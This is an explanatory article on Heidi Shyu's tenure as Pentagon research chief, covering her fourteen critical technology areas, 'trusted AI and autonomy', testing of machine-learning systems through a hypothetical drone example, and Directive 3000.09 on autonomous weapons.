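# Heidi Shyu on AI and autonomy as critical defense technologies

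## Shyu's career and the powers of her office

Heidi Shyu is an American engineer who was the Pentagon's chief technology officer from July 2021 to January 2025. Her formal title was Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, a post that the president fills with the Senate's consent. In February 2022 she issued a list of fourteen technologies that the military should treat as critical, including "Trusted AI and Autonomy." She also argued that the armed services should adopt commercial AI quickly once there was evidence that it worked. Her ability to bring this about depended on the powers of her office, which had wide authority over research but very little over purchasing.

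### From radar engineering to Army procurement

Shyu studied mathematics in Canada and then engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles. As Thomas recounts in *Heidi Shyu Marching to Confirmation as DOD Technology Chief* (2021), she worked at the aerospace and defense companies Hughes Aircraft, Litton Industries and Grumman before holding a long series of management jobs at Raytheon, one of the largest American weapons makers. There she managed an electromagnetics laboratory and led antenna and radar work for the Joint Strike Fighter, the program that produced the F-35. She later directed the company's work on unmanned combat vehicles and became its vice president for unmanned and reconnaissance systems.

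Those last two jobs were the closest her industrial career came to autonomy, which her 2022 memo defined as the engineering of robots that perform tasks with less need for human interaction. Most of her other industry work was on sensors, and the National Academy of Engineering cited her radar, electro-optical and infrared systems when it elected her in 2019. She had built machines that might carry AI, but her background was not in machine learning.

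Shyu sat on the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board from 2000 to 2010 and chaired it from 2005 to 2008. She joined the Army's acquisition office in 2010, became its acting head in 2011 and, after Senate confirmation in 2012, ran it until January 2016. That job covered both research and procurement. She then worked as a consultant and sat on corporate boards, including that of the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center. By the time she returned to the Pentagon, no under secretary on its central staff oversaw both research and procurement.

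President Biden nominated Shyu as under secretary of defense for research and engineering in April 2021, and the Senate confirmed her by voice vote on July 22. Michael Griffin was the first to hold the post after Congress raised it to its present rank, as Thropp noted in *Senate Confirms Heidi Shyu as DOD's Under Secretary for Research and Engineering* (2021).

### What the office directs, and where its authority stops

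The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Emil Michael* cites section 133a of title 10 of the US Code, which requires the president to choose as under secretary a civilian with an extensive background in technology, science or engineering and experience of managing complex programs. The under secretary sets policy for defense research and supervises technology development, prototyping, experiments and developmental testing. Engineers do developmental testing while a system is still in design, to find its faults and check it against its specification. A separate director is responsible for operational testing, in which typical users try the system in realistic conditions.

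Several agencies came with the post. In her opening statement on April 6, 2022, printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript *The Department of Defense's Posture for Support and Fostering Innovation* (2022), Shyu listed five:

- the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research
- the Missile Defense Agency
- the Space Development Agency
- the Test Resource Management Center, which looks after test ranges and facilities
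- the Defense Innovation Unit, which prototypes commercial technology for military users and which left her chain of command in 2023

Outside these fields, the under secretary advises the Secretary of Defense and the Deputy Secretary, but others decide. William LaPlante, who ran the neighboring acquisition office for most of Shyu's term, compared a weapon to a new house. The owners have to agree on what they want, the money has to be available in the right year, and a builder has to be under contract. LaPlante told a House subcommittee in March 2023 that no one in the Pentagon below the Deputy Secretary makes all three decisions (House Armed Services Committee, *Science, Technology, and Innovation at the Department of Defense*, 2024). Shyu could not make any of them for a system that the Army, Navy or Air Force would have to buy.

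Mike Gallagher, the subcommittee's chairman, had brought a timeline to the same hearing. In 2007, American troops in the Middle East received a small number of commercial devices that protected them from roadside bombs. The services then took six years to write a formal requirement for the device and five more to move it through planning and budgeting. The Defense Innovation Unit built a prototype in two years, and contracting took another three. Prototyping, the stage over which an official like Shyu has real control, took two of the sixteen years. Gallagher chose the case to make a point, and LaPlante said he did not know its details, so it does not show how long the process takes on average. It does suggest that a faster laboratory would have saved little time.

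The services can also drop a technology that the research side, or Congress, would like to keep. James Langevin, who chaired the corresponding House subcommittee a year earlier, complained that the Navy had in effect shelved the electromagnetic rail gun, which launches projectiles with electric current instead of an explosive charge. He called the decision "incredibly disappointing" in his opening statement in the House Armed Services Committee's *Reviewing Department of Defense Science and Technology Strategy, Policy, and Programs* (2023). Shyu was a witness at the hearing, along with the research chiefs of the three military departments.

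Some of her stated aims ran into the same limit. In her *Honorable Heidi Shyu Opening Statement for Senate Confirmation Hearing*, she told senators that sustaining existing equipment took 70 percent of a weapon system's total cost, against 30 percent for developing and buying it, and that the department should try to reverse the ratio. But sustainment is in the title of the other under secretary, LaPlante, who gave the same 70 percent figure in March 2023. Changing the ratio was never her office's job. The military may also keep a system for forty or fifty years, so nobody could have expected much change in two. She seems to have understood the limits of her office, since in the same statement she called flexible contracting "critical" to her plans and promised to work on it with the acquisition chief.

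### Who was responsible for AI

The department also split responsibility for AI. In written answers to the Senate committee in 2021, Shyu said that research and engineering matured the technology and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center fielded it. Maturing a technology means paying for research and prototypes until it works well enough to use. Fielding it means getting it to military units with the data, training and upkeep it needs there. The Pentagon had founded the center in 2018 to field AI.

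In 2022 a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office absorbed the center, along with the department's data and digital-service teams. Its head reported to the Deputy Secretary, not to Shyu. When she named AI a critical technology, she could steer research money toward it, but deployment was up to the new office and the armed services.

Shyu's share of the department's AI work was still large. In *Outpacing China*, her written testimony from February 2024, she put DARPA's portfolio at about 250 active programs and said that 70 percent of them were using or advancing AI "in some fashion". That phrase could cover a materials project that runs a machine-learning model on its data, so the figure is better evidence of how far AI had spread through defense research than of how much of that research was about AI. When Senator Rick Scott asked in April 2022 how many projects her office worked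 on in a year, Shyu said she could not tell him because the office covered the entire department, and added that AI alone had more than 700 programs. She was evidently counting work across the Pentagon, much of which other people ran.

### The 2018 split

Until February 2018, a single under secretary handled acquisition, technology and logistics, with the head of research as a subordinate. Congress split that office in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017. One half became the post Shyu later held, and the other the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees buying and upkeep. According to Thomas, lawmakers wanted to give groundbreaking technology more attention and to free risky development work from the caution of procurement officials.

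The opposing worry is that a research office with no role in buying will produce things that nobody buys. Senator Tim Kaine, who leaned toward that view, asked Shyu at the April 2022 hearing whether the split had helped innovation. She told the Senate Armed Services Committee's panel that there were "pros and cons". She could spend more time on research and development, but two people now had to sit in the same meetings and agree. If she did not work closely with the acquisition office, she said, she would create "an island of just S&T [science and technology] that never transitions".

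Kaine then asked for a project on which the two offices were working well together. Shyu did not name one. She had been in office for more than eight months, but the Senate had not yet confirmed LaPlante, and she said she could not wait for him to arrive. Kaine pointed out that this was another drawback of having two offices, since one can be ready while the other has no confirmed head.

A year later she could describe a procedure. Her office would demonstrate a prototype, and the Joint Staff, the regional commands and the services would judge whether they needed it. If they did, she would "turn right to Bill LaPlante" to speed it into the field. LaPlante, sitting beside her, told the House Armed Services Committee's panel that the Pentagon should write its prototype contracts so that a success leads straight into production, and that "we don't do that nearly enough". He blamed the training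 of acquisition staff and the rule that prototypes and production draw on different categories of money.

Congress later gave Shyu's office three assistant secretaries, for science and technology, critical technologies, and mission capabilities. Aprille Ericsson, the nominee for the science and technology post, described the arrangement in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Aprille Joy Ericsson*. The critical technologies post dates from July 2023, and acting officials filled it for the rest of Shyu's term. Michael Dodd, its first permanent holder, took office in September 2025.

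### Programs of record, transition and the valley of death

Three terms recur in nearly everything Shyu said about adoption. A program of record is a weapon or system with its own approved line in the defense budget. Transition is a technology's move from research or prototype to purchase and use by the armed services. The valley of death is the gap between prototype and purchase, where working prototypes fail because no budget line funds buying them.

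The gap results from how the Pentagon budgets. It plans its spending through a process that goes back to Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, and its central planning document takes two years to prepare. At her confirmation hearing, in an exchange that Thomas reports, Shyu explained that a technology must already be in the plan to become a program of record. Unless somebody foresaw two years earlier that it would be ready now, the department must wait two years to buy it. A large contractor can survive the wait on its other business. A start-up with one product may not, and Shyu told senators in 2022 that this is "exactly why small companies die on the vine". If an exercise convinces commanders that they want 1,000 units of something, she said, a firm that has built only a few cannot "flip a light switch" and supply them the next day. She wanted a fund that could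 pay such a firm to expand while it waited for money from the regular budget.

Two of Shyu's agency heads told the Senate Armed Services Committee's panel how often their projects ran into trouble. Stefanie Tompkins of DARPA said that about 23 percent of the agency's efforts went nowhere, usually because the idea was too ambitious and did not work. Michael Brown of the Defense Innovation Unit said that 25 to 30 percent of its projects had trouble getting the right money at the right time, including some where the company had already built a successful prototype. Only Brown's figure describes the valley of death. A research agency that takes risks ought to have some failures of the kind Tompkins described.

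Shyu added that the department cannot fully count its successes either. By her account a technology can transition in at least five ways:

- into a program of record
- into a commercial product
- to a prime contractor, which designs it into something that the Pentagon later buys
- as software that goes directly to operators
- to a smaller supplier, whose component ends up inside a prime contractor's system

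For the last of these, she said, the department has no contractual mechanism to trace what happened. Her example came from Raytheon. DARPA had paid about $1.5 million for work on packaging microwave electronics, and the work suggested a new design for a radar antenna that steers its beam electronically. Shyu developed the design into a prototype, which helped Raytheon win the radar contract for the Navy's F/A-18E/F fighter. The process took a decade and led, she said, to a product line worth billions of dollars in profit. "Nobody probably has a record," she told the senators; she knew the story because she had been part of it. Her point was that the Pentagon often has nothing better than one participant's memory of a success, which cannot substitute for a transition rate.

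By 2024, following a department strategy from the year before, she was speaking of three valleys: from laboratory to prototype, from prototype to product, and from product to production at scale. The distinction matters for AI and autonomy because a drone company may cross the first two with private money and still fail at the third. In *Outpacing China*, Shyu also wrote that the valleys "are as much about information as they are about capital", meaning that engineers have to stay in touch at every stage with the people who will use the equipment.

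### Testimony and succession

Her public testimony to Congress in these years includes five hearings.

| Date | Body | Subject | Other witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 25, 2021 | Senate Armed Services Committee | Her nomination | |
| April 6, 2022 | Senate subcommittee on emerging threats and capabilities | Support for innovation | Stefanie Tompkins (DARPA), Michael Brown (Defense Innovation Unit) |
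| May 12, 2022 | House subcommittee on cyber, innovative technologies and information systems | Science and technology budget for fiscal 2023 | Research officials of the Air Force, Army and Navy |
| March 23, 2023 | House subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation | Science and technology budget for fiscal 2024 | William LaPlante (acquisition) |
| February 15, 2024 | House Armed Services Committee | Competition with China and the speed of innovation | William LaPlante, Doug Beck (Defense Innovation Unit) |

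The public transcripts have gaps because both House subcommittees scheduled closed sessions after the open ones, and in April 2022 Shyu repeatedly answered questions about particular weapons by offering a classified briefing. She spoke much more freely about budgets, contracts and hiring than about what any system could do.

Shyu left office on January 20, 2025, with the change of administration. James Mazol served as acting under secretary until May 20, when Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, took over. Later that year, officials began calling the department the Department of War. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for James Mazol* uses the title Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering for her old post.

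## The fourteen critical technology areas and the case for competing with China

Shyu had little say over what the armed services bought, but she could decide which technologies the department's researchers should put first. In a six-page memo dated February 1, 2022, the Department of Defense's *USD(R&E) Technology Vision for an Era of Competition*, she replaced the eleven modernization priorities her office had when she arrived with fourteen "critical technology areas." She attached no budgets or deadlines to them, so the memo is good evidence of her priorities and reasons, but not of what the department later spent or achieved.

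### Who should develop what

Shyu sorted the areas into three categories by who was likely to lead their development. She explained them most plainly two months later in her written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Honorable Heidi Shyu* (2022).

| Category | Areas | What Shyu wanted the Pentagon to do |
|---|---|---|
| Seed areas | Biotechnology; quantum science; future wireless networks ("FutureG"); advanced materials | Support early work in laboratories and universities |
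| Adoption areas | Trusted AI and autonomy; integrated networks; microelectronics; space technology; renewable energy; advanced computing and software; human-machine interfaces | Bring in what industry has already developed |
| Defense-specific areas | Directed energy (lasers and microwave weapons); hypersonics (weapons that fly at five times the speed of sound or more); integrated sensing and cyber | Lead the research itself |

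Companies fund improvements to batteries and chips because civilians buy them, but hypersonic missiles have almost no buyers except governments. Shyu therefore concluded that the department should save its development money for things only the military needs and adopt the best commercial technology for the rest. AI and autonomy fall into the second group because companies were already building both for civilian customers.

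In April 2022, Shyu gave a panel of the Senate Armed Services Committee the example of Elroy, a commercial company that had developed a cargo drone. She said the drone could carry 300 pounds for 300 miles. Private investors had already paid for its development. "Literally we can just buy rather than trying to reinvent," she said.

A cargo drone is easy to classify because carrying boxes is much the same job in military and civilian use. A drone that has to keep flying while an enemy jams its navigation has no exact civilian counterpart, even if much of its software is commercial. Military AI often falls between the adoption and defense-specific categories in this way. Shyu wrote in the memo that many technologies might cross from one category to another, but she did not work out what that meant for AI.

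At the same hearing, Michael Brown of the Defense Innovation Unit said, "Eleven of the 14, 80 percent, are commercial." Shyu had put only seven, or half, in the category where industry leads. Brown's total requires counting the four seed areas as commercial too, which is generous. Shyu expected much of the pioneering work in those areas to come from laboratories and academics, and she warned in her written testimony that high initial costs deter private investors from many critical technologies. Industry does have some role in the seed areas, since there are quantum and biotechnology companies and Shyu described FutureG as a joint effort with industry.

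Brown was making a case for his own unit, whose successes, he said, came to less than 1 percent of the department's procurement budget. Whether seven or eleven of the fourteen areas count as commercial matters because faster purchasing helps with a product that a company already sells but does very little for a quantum sensor that still needs ten years in a laboratory. AI is commercial by either count.

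### What Shyu meant by AI and autonomy

In the Department of Defense memo, Shyu defined AI as the software engineering discipline of extending what software can do to "tasks that currently require human intelligence." Because of the word "currently," a task drops out of the definition once ordinary software can do it. Machine learning is the part of AI in which engineers train a model on example data, simulations or real experience instead of programming its behavior directly. In the same entry, autonomy concerns robots that need less human interaction.

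AI and autonomy overlap but are not the same. An aircraft that follows hand-written rules can be autonomous without machine learning, and a program that sorts intelligence reports can use AI without being autonomous. A software agent that acts by itself inside a computer network is harder to classify because it is not a robot.

Shyu did not define "trusted." The closest she came was promising that the department would focus on "evidence-based AI-assurance and enabling operational effectiveness." AI assurance is evidence, mainly from testing, that a system does what it should in the conditions where people will use it. The memo's only similar language is in the entry on computing and software, which calls for new software whose development and testing "establish confidence in its performance." Shyu did not name a test, a passing standard or a responsible office, and other rules governed how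 the department was supposed to produce the evidence.

She also wrote that trusted AI and autonomous systems were "imperative to dominate future conflicts." She offered no argument for this, though a six-page memo covering fourteen fields may not have been the place for one. It is still a large claim to leave unsupported, given that she asked for evidence about the systems themselves in the same entry.

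Her office later published shorter descriptions of the areas on its website, under the heading *Critical Technologies (ASD(CT))*. The entry on AI keeps the definitions of machine learning and autonomy but omits the definition of AI and the sentence on assurance. The staff probably cut these to save space, since they also cut the definition of hypersonics. They regrouped the areas too, listing AI as an "enabling technology" and the three defense-specific areas as "applied technology." The advice on industry was much the same as before. Officials should "fast follow the commercial sector where appropriate" and take the lead elsewhere.

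### The 2023 strategy

The memo was meant to preview a complete strategy. FedScoop's *Heidi Shyu gives first glance at new vision for DOD technology research* reported that a department spokesperson said to expect the strategy by late spring or early summer of 2022. The Department of Defense released its *National Defense Science & Technology Strategy 2023* on May 9, 2023, about a year late. Congress had asked for such a strategy almost five years earlier, according to the American Institute of Physics, whose policy news service described the twelve-page unclassified version as "a broad outline."

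The strategy has three "lines of effort":

- **Focus on the joint mission.** The department would simulate whole military campaigns to estimate which technologies would matter most, then try the promising ones in field experiments involving several services.
- **Create and field capabilities at speed and scale.** Researchers would work with purchasing officials from an early stage, private investors would help pay for neglected technologies, and users' feedback would decide which prototypes to drop.
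- **Ensure the foundations for research and development.** This meant better laboratories, test ranges and computing, and more scientists and engineers.

AI appears in the document only in the lists of critical areas. Department officials did not specify which military tasks they wanted AI for, which uses they would avoid, or how they would carry out the memo's promise of assurance. A classified version may include more detail. The public version's main text also omits space technology from the adoption areas, apparently by mistake, although a list in the margin includes all fourteen critical areas.

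The strategy's additions to the memo are mostly about method. The memo has a sentence or two on experiments and almost nothing on keeping technology out of rivals' hands. In the strategy, officials proposed "carefully targeted controls" on sensitive technology, along with closer sharing among allies. They also promised to reassess the list continually, using better data.

The document does not rank the fourteen areas or set a budget for any of them, and it promises to get rid of "outdated legacy systems" without naming one. Almost the only forward-looking number in it is the target of about 2,500 science and engineering scholarships over five years.

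Shyu's testimony from the same period has equally little detail on AI. In April 2022 she gave senators written updates on wireless networks, biotechnology, microelectronics and hypersonics. In her *Statement of the Honorable Heidi Shyu* (2023), prepared for a House hearing that March, she wrote that the new budget request funded all fourteen areas, and she singled out quantum science, wireless and microelectronics for increases. On AI, she reported that the department had delivered new tools that would "help extend U.S. dominance in undersea warfare," but she did not describe the tools or give any results. The secrecy of submarine warfare may explain the lack of detail, as may the fact that another office was responsible for fielding AI. Even so, these documents contain much more about her plans for microchips than about her plans for AI.

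### Competing without matching

Shyu named China once in the 2022 memo, in a phrase about challenges "from rising seas to a rising China." Elsewhere she wrote of "strategic competitors." The 2023 strategy is more direct, calling China the department's "pacing challenge," the rival against which it measures its plans. That year Shyu told a defense industry conference that she was "laser focused on critical technologies to deter and counter China," according to Editorji's *This Taiwan-born tech whiz is helping US counter China's military advances*.

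Her argument starts from the fact that American rivals can buy advanced commercial technology too. Brown went further, telling the senators that commercial products reach adversaries as soon as they reach the Pentagon, and that a new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months, faster than the budget cycle. The advantage therefore goes to whoever uses the technology sooner, or in a way the other side has not prepared for. Shyu pointed to Ukraine, where she said commercial technologies combined with conventional weapons had been changing the nature of the conflict.

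She also concluded that the United States should avoid competitions in which each side tries to have more of the same weapon. In the memo she recommended "sidestepping symmetric arms races" through creative uses of new technology. The 2023 strategy likewise warned against "wasteful technology races." In the Editorji profile, she said that an opponent's 1,000 missiles did not oblige her to have 1,001. China can outproduce the United States in many kinds of hardware, so a contest over quantity would favor China.

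Hypersonic weapons are the best available test of how far she applied this. In an October interview with Defense One (2021), Shyu agreed with critics that the Pentagon's hypersonic projects, for which it was then asking Congress for $2.865 billion, cost too much. In April 2022 she told senators that hypersonics was not a "horse race" in which the United States needed eleven weapons because an opponent had ten. But in the same answer she said that the Army would field a hypersonic weapon the next year and the Navy in fiscal 2025. She added that the Air Force was testing one and starting another, and that the department was developing a cruise missile with Australia.

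The two positions are compatible if Shyu meant only that the United States need not build as many hypersonic weapons as its rivals, since it was plainly going to build some. She said that analysts had compared hypersonic and conventional weapons against different types of targets, and she offered the senators a classified briefing on the results. Without those results, outsiders cannot judge whether the hypersonic programs were an alternative to an arms race or part of one.

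She gave the public even less detail about AI. Her reasoning implies that the Pentagon should find uses of AI that China would struggle to copy or counter, but her memo and the strategy contain no examples. Her reasoning also implies that success depends on how quickly the armed services adopt new technology, which her office had little control over.

Officials disagreed, at least in tone, about how the competition was going. Brown said in 2022, "We are losing our technological edge," and thought the United States should aim for at least parity in many fields and superiority in some. Shyu wrote in her 2023 testimony that the country had an "undeniable advantage" and that China wanted to erase it but "has not succeeded in doing so." Both could be right if the lead was shrinking but still there. Shyu had told the Senate a year earlier that the American share of world innovation was falling,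 as measured by patents, research funding and graduates in science and engineering.

She gave no numbers for that decline. According to *Testimony Before Senate Foreign Relations Committee*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, China produces more than twice as many science and technology graduates a year as the United States and invests about as much in research. China has roughly four times the population, so the gap in graduates reflects its size more than an unusual emphasis on science. A country's share can also fall while its output grows. If Shyu was right that using technology matters more than having it, these totals are a weak guide to which country would fight better with AI.

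Shyu's support for open research was in tension with the more protective parts of the strategy. She wrote in 2022 that putting up barriers to international research collaboration "does us a grave disservice," since working with foreign scientists is one of the best ways to find out what they know. The 2023 strategy called for both open science in general and protection for sensitive technologies "early in the development cycle." This approach is sensible but limited, because controls can delay a rival's access to technology that has not yet spread but do little to keep a rival from getting a commercial product already sold worldwide.

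### From fourteen areas to six

The most prominent critic of the list was Shyu's successor, Emil Michael. In August 2025 he told reporters that each holder of the job adds technologies without removing any, until "the criticality gets diluted," Breaking Defense reported. The move from eleven priorities to fourteen fits his description. In May 2026 he told senators that he had inherited a "laundry list" that spread resources thin and slowed progress, according to the War Department's account. An unnamed former official made a similar point in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Research Chief Tightens List of Top Technology Priorities*, saying that nothing on a list is a priority if the list is too broad.

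Shyu does not seem to have answered in public, but her memo suggests what she might have said. The three categories were a way of setting priorities, because they separated technologies the Pentagon should pay to invent from those it should buy. Many of the fields also depend on one another, as AI does on chips and networks. This is a decent defense of the categories, but it does not help an official who can fund only one of two areas in the same category, so Michael was right on that point. His claim that the list slowed progress is harder to assess, because the memo allocated no money and he did not name a project that suffered.

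On November 17, 2025, Michael released a list of six areas, as the War Department confirmed on its research and engineering website:

- applied AI
- biomanufacturing
- contested logistics, meaning the supply of forces under attack
- quantum and battlefield information dominance
- scaled directed energy
- scaled hypersonics

Five of the six areas have a clear predecessor on Shyu's list. The sixth, contested logistics, is new as a separate area, though she had already cited it as a reason to invest in biotechnology and renewable energy. The cuts fell mainly on her adoption areas, of which only AI remains a separate area. Cushman observed in *Special Report*, written for the defense publisher Janes, that many of the older priorities had civilian as well as military uses or were further from combat. In *Department of Defense Narrows R&D Priorities List*, McKenzie (2025) attributed the change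 to a wish to deliver applied technologies faster. The department planned to organize the work in "sprints" of 12 to 36 months, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

Technologies dropped from the list did not necessarily lose funding. Michael told senators in 2026 that space and microelectronics remained priorities and would still be funded. His testimony makes the shorter list look somewhat less drastic than it would if judged only by the number of areas cut, and it weakens his complaint about the longer list.

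Seapower's *War Department Narrows Technology Development Focus to Half Dozen Areas*, a reprint of the Pentagon's own news story, lists "applied AI" where Shyu had "Trusted AI and Autonomy," and links the new priorities to the AI Action Plan that the White House released in July 2025. The new area ranges from back-office work to front-line combat. Dropping "trusted" shifts the name's emphasis from having grounds to rely on AI to using it. The new name did not by itself change any testing requirement, because Shyu's label had never created one.

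A reorganization also gave Michael direct control of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, a power Shyu had lacked. In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, beginning with Google's Gemini for Government. This is the kind of commercial adoption Shyu had called for. By May 2026, Michael said, 1.4 million of the department's 3 million people had used the platform, all on unclassified networks. That figure counts anyone who has used it at all, so it doesn't measure how much the AI helped them.

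## Trust and testing in military AI: her statements and the rules

Shyu's 2022 memo did not define "trusted," but she had partly explained the term in 2021, in written replies to the Senate Armed Services Committee before her confirmation. She described trust in machine learning, and trusted autonomy, as part of "mission assurance," the military's term for making sure that a force can carry out its task even under attack or after something breaks. Only test results could show whether a particular system deserved that trust.

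On this view, a system earns trust for a particular job. A program that finds tanks reliably in clear desert images may be useless in a snowy forest, so a commander needs to know how well it will work on the mission at hand.

Shyu also told the committee that the department's test processes did not yet suit autonomous systems that use AI. Engineers can check a conventional missile's control software against written rules for how it should respond to each input. Nobody writes such rules for a machine-learning model, and its behavior on unfamiliar inputs is hard to predict. Retraining can also change its responses to inputs the engineers never meant to affect, so a test report may soon be out of date. She proposed involving testers from the start of a program and treating contractor, developmental and operational testing as one continuum.

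### Testing as a continuum

In contractor testing, the first stage, the company that builds the system tests it, often on data and in conditions it chooses. These tests are quick and cheap, but the company wants its product to pass. Engineers then do developmental testing, followed by operational testing with typical users. In a linear process, each group waits for the previous one to finish, so soldiers at the end may be the first to notice a basic problem, when fixing it is most expensive.

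In a continuum, the groups plan together and use one another's data, and the engineers learn what users discover. Starting early matters especially for machine learning because some evidence is hard to create afterward. For example, testers may want a set of images that the developers have never used for training, or a log of the model's detections and confidence levels, and somebody has to ask for these before the work is done.

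In a hypothetical example, a small drone carries a model that spots armored vehicles and alerts an operator. It passes all three kinds of test, and the Army fields it. The enemy then drapes its vehicles in netting, and the model starts to miss them. The company collects pictures of netted vehicles, retrains the model and sends out a new version.

Suppose the drone surveys an area with 20 armored vehicles, all under netting, and 500 civilian trucks. The old version finds 16 of the armored vehicles and wrongly flags 10 trucks. The new version finds 19 but wrongly flags 30 trucks with tarpaulins over their loads, because it has also learned to associate loose fabric with armor.

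A test on netted vehicles alone would show an improvement from 80 to 95 percent. Yet the share of alerts that point to a real armored vehicle has dropped from 62 percent (16 of 26) to 39 percent (19 of 49). An operator who kept relying on the alerts as before would now be wrong more often than right.

| Test | Run again in a linear process? | Run again in a continuous process? |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's test on netted vehicles | Yes | Yes |
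| Contractor's test on the original images, including civilian trucks | Only if the company chooses | Yes, automatically |
| Developmental test of the model on the drone's own camera and processor | No, unless officials reopen the program | Yes, where the change could matter |
| Operational test with soldiers and decoys | No | Yes, in a shorter trial that includes false alerts |
| Checks on the accuracy of alerts in the field | No standing arrangement | Yes, with results sent to the developers |

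The linear column is a simplification, since a careful program manager could order more tests. The approach in the continuous column is difficult because nobody can repeat every test after each update, so testers must judge which old results still hold. The Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025), on testing and evaluating AI-enabled systems, warns that rapid changes to a system make it harder for testers to "generalize results from particular tests." It recommends early involvement and ongoing evaluation, much as Shyu did in 2021.

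They also recommended formal methods, which prove mathematically that software has a given property. In the drone example, engineers might prove that the flight software never commands a route outside a set area, but they could not prove that the model will never mistake a truck for a tank, because nobody has a complete mathematical description of what a tank looks like.

A more basic worry is that the continuum could make testers less independent. Congress created a separate director of operational testing so that the people who develop and buy a weapon would not also evaluate it. A tester who has spent three years helping to improve a drone may find it harder to fail it. The groups can share data and still leave the final judgment to someone outside the program, but early involvement makes that separation harder to keep.

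Testing also takes time, which Shyu wanted to save. At the April 2022 hearing, Michael Brown of the Defense Innovation Unit told the Senate Armed Services Committee's panel that his unit's fastest software project, for the commands that defend North America, took just under a year. He said that testing determined how long it took, and he did not want to compromise on testing because "there are big consequences of making mistakes."

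Stefanie Tompkins of DARPA described a way to shorten the wait. Her agency was developing AI-assisted simulations that run faster than real time and test thousands of situations. Researchers would combine these with live tests and human decision-makers, and feed the results back into the simulation. DARPA planned to hand the capability to Shyu's Test Resource Management Center. Such simulations could greatly reduce the flying needed, but they would reveal the tarpaulin problem only if their designers included tarpaulins.

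Shyu said almost nothing about AI at that hearing. She gave her figure of more than 700 programs and mentioned that nearly half of the department's 416 new science scholars were studying computer science, software or AI.

### Cheap drones, deception and simple controls

Shyu explained her reasons more fully in an October 2021 interview, Defense One's *Pentagon's Top Science Official Adds to Tech-Breakthrough Wishlist* (2021). She said industry was already spending billions of dollars on AI and autonomy, and she wanted to make sure that "we converge on trusted AI ML, trusted autonomy." She considered both critical to building "affordable, attributable, survivable unmanned platforms." Defense One printed "attributable," but she almost certainly meant "attritable," Pentagon jargon for equipment cheap enough to lose.

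Cheap drones need trustworthy software because a force that flies them in large numbers cannot give each one its own pilot. A drone's price is a poor guide to how much testing that software needs. A cheap drone that strikes the wrong truck does as much harm as an expensive one would, and a fleet running the same model will repeat the mistake. Yet the low price tempts buyers to test less, since losing a drone costs little.

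The article presents her approach as putting testing, safety and careful use ahead of rushing out new tools. That comparison is the reporter's, and a month later Shyu herself emphasized speed. She told Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that the way to build confidence during technological disruption was to "embrace these changes and move forward rapidly" (Vergun, 2021, *DOD, with help from partners, on cusp of cutting-edge innovations*). She wanted to replace linear development with repeated rounds of design, prototyping and experiment. Frequent experiments can build confidence if they expose failures and engineers have time to fix them, but not if each round mainly serves to get the next version out sooner.

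In the same speech, Shyu called for AI and autonomy "resilient to spoofing." Spoofing means deceiving a machine with false signals, such as a fake satellite-navigation broadcast. Resilience to spoofing was one of the few specific properties she attached to the word "trusted," and testers can check it by having a team try to fool the system. The need for this resilience also sets military AI apart from most commercial AI, since a delivery company rarely faces an opponent who studies its drones to mislead them.

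In early 2022, Shyu discussed human-machine interfaces, the screens and controls people use to operate equipment, for weapons in general. She said soldiers needed weeks, months or even years of training to become proficient with many systems, and she called this "ridiculous." She wanted weapons to be as intuitive as cell phones (Lopez, 2022, *Simplified human/machine interfaces top list of critical DOD technologies*).

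This goal is reasonable for most equipment, but with AI it can conflict with trust. Training teaches people how to use a machine and also when to doubt it. In the drone example, a plain red box around each suspected vehicle would be easy to read, but it would look the same after the update, when most of the boxes were wrong.

### Her office on AI in 2023 and 2024

In June 2023 Shyu's office held a three-day conference on trusted AI and autonomy at a facility of MITRE, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers. DefenseScoop's *Inside the DOD's trusted AI and autonomy tech review* (2023) reports that more than 200 people attended, from the government and about 60 outside organizations. In her keynote, Shyu discussed areas for investment and a plan for "AI hubs." The working sessions covered large language models, deception, lethal autonomy and "intelligent edge retraining," which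 means updating a model on or near the device that uses it. Edge retraining would let a drone adapt to new netting within hours, but it could also leave every drone in a fleet with a slightly different model that no test team had seen.

Shyu's staff said more about generative AI than she did. Before the conference, Maynard Holliday, who worked for her, talked to Breaking Defense about going beyond ChatGPT to AI that the military could trust. Afterward, an unnamed senior official told DefenseScoop about "constitutional AI," in which a model evaluates its own outputs against a written set of principles. This can make a chatbot less likely to give harmful answers, but it does not establish that the answers are true and has little bearing on whether a drone can recognize a truck.

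When Shyu spoke about AI, she usually talked about getting it into use. At a technology conference in Virginia, apparently in 2024, she said her office had studied specific military scenarios and "started looking for AI prototypes that will accelerate and pull through," according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD's Heidi Shyu Points to Joint Capabilities for AI Agility*. She also said she would buy foreign technology that worked in the department's comparative tests. That rule is sensible for a finished product like night-vision goggles, but an AI model may change every few months, and a test shows only that the tested version works.

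Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that AI and autonomy topped Shyu's list of technologies for operating inside heavily defended enemy territory. The enemy is likely to jam communications there, so a machine may have to act with little or no human supervision. This makes it one of the hardest settings in which to justify trusting autonomy.

### Directive 3000.09

Trust in autonomous weapons was also a matter of formal policy. On January 25, 2023, the department reissued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not ban such weapons.

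The drone in the illustration falls outside the definition as long as it only raises alerts and a person decides what to attack. If the Army gave it a warhead and let it choose its own targets, it would generally need approval from senior officials at two stages:

- before formal development, from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff
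- before fielding, from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman

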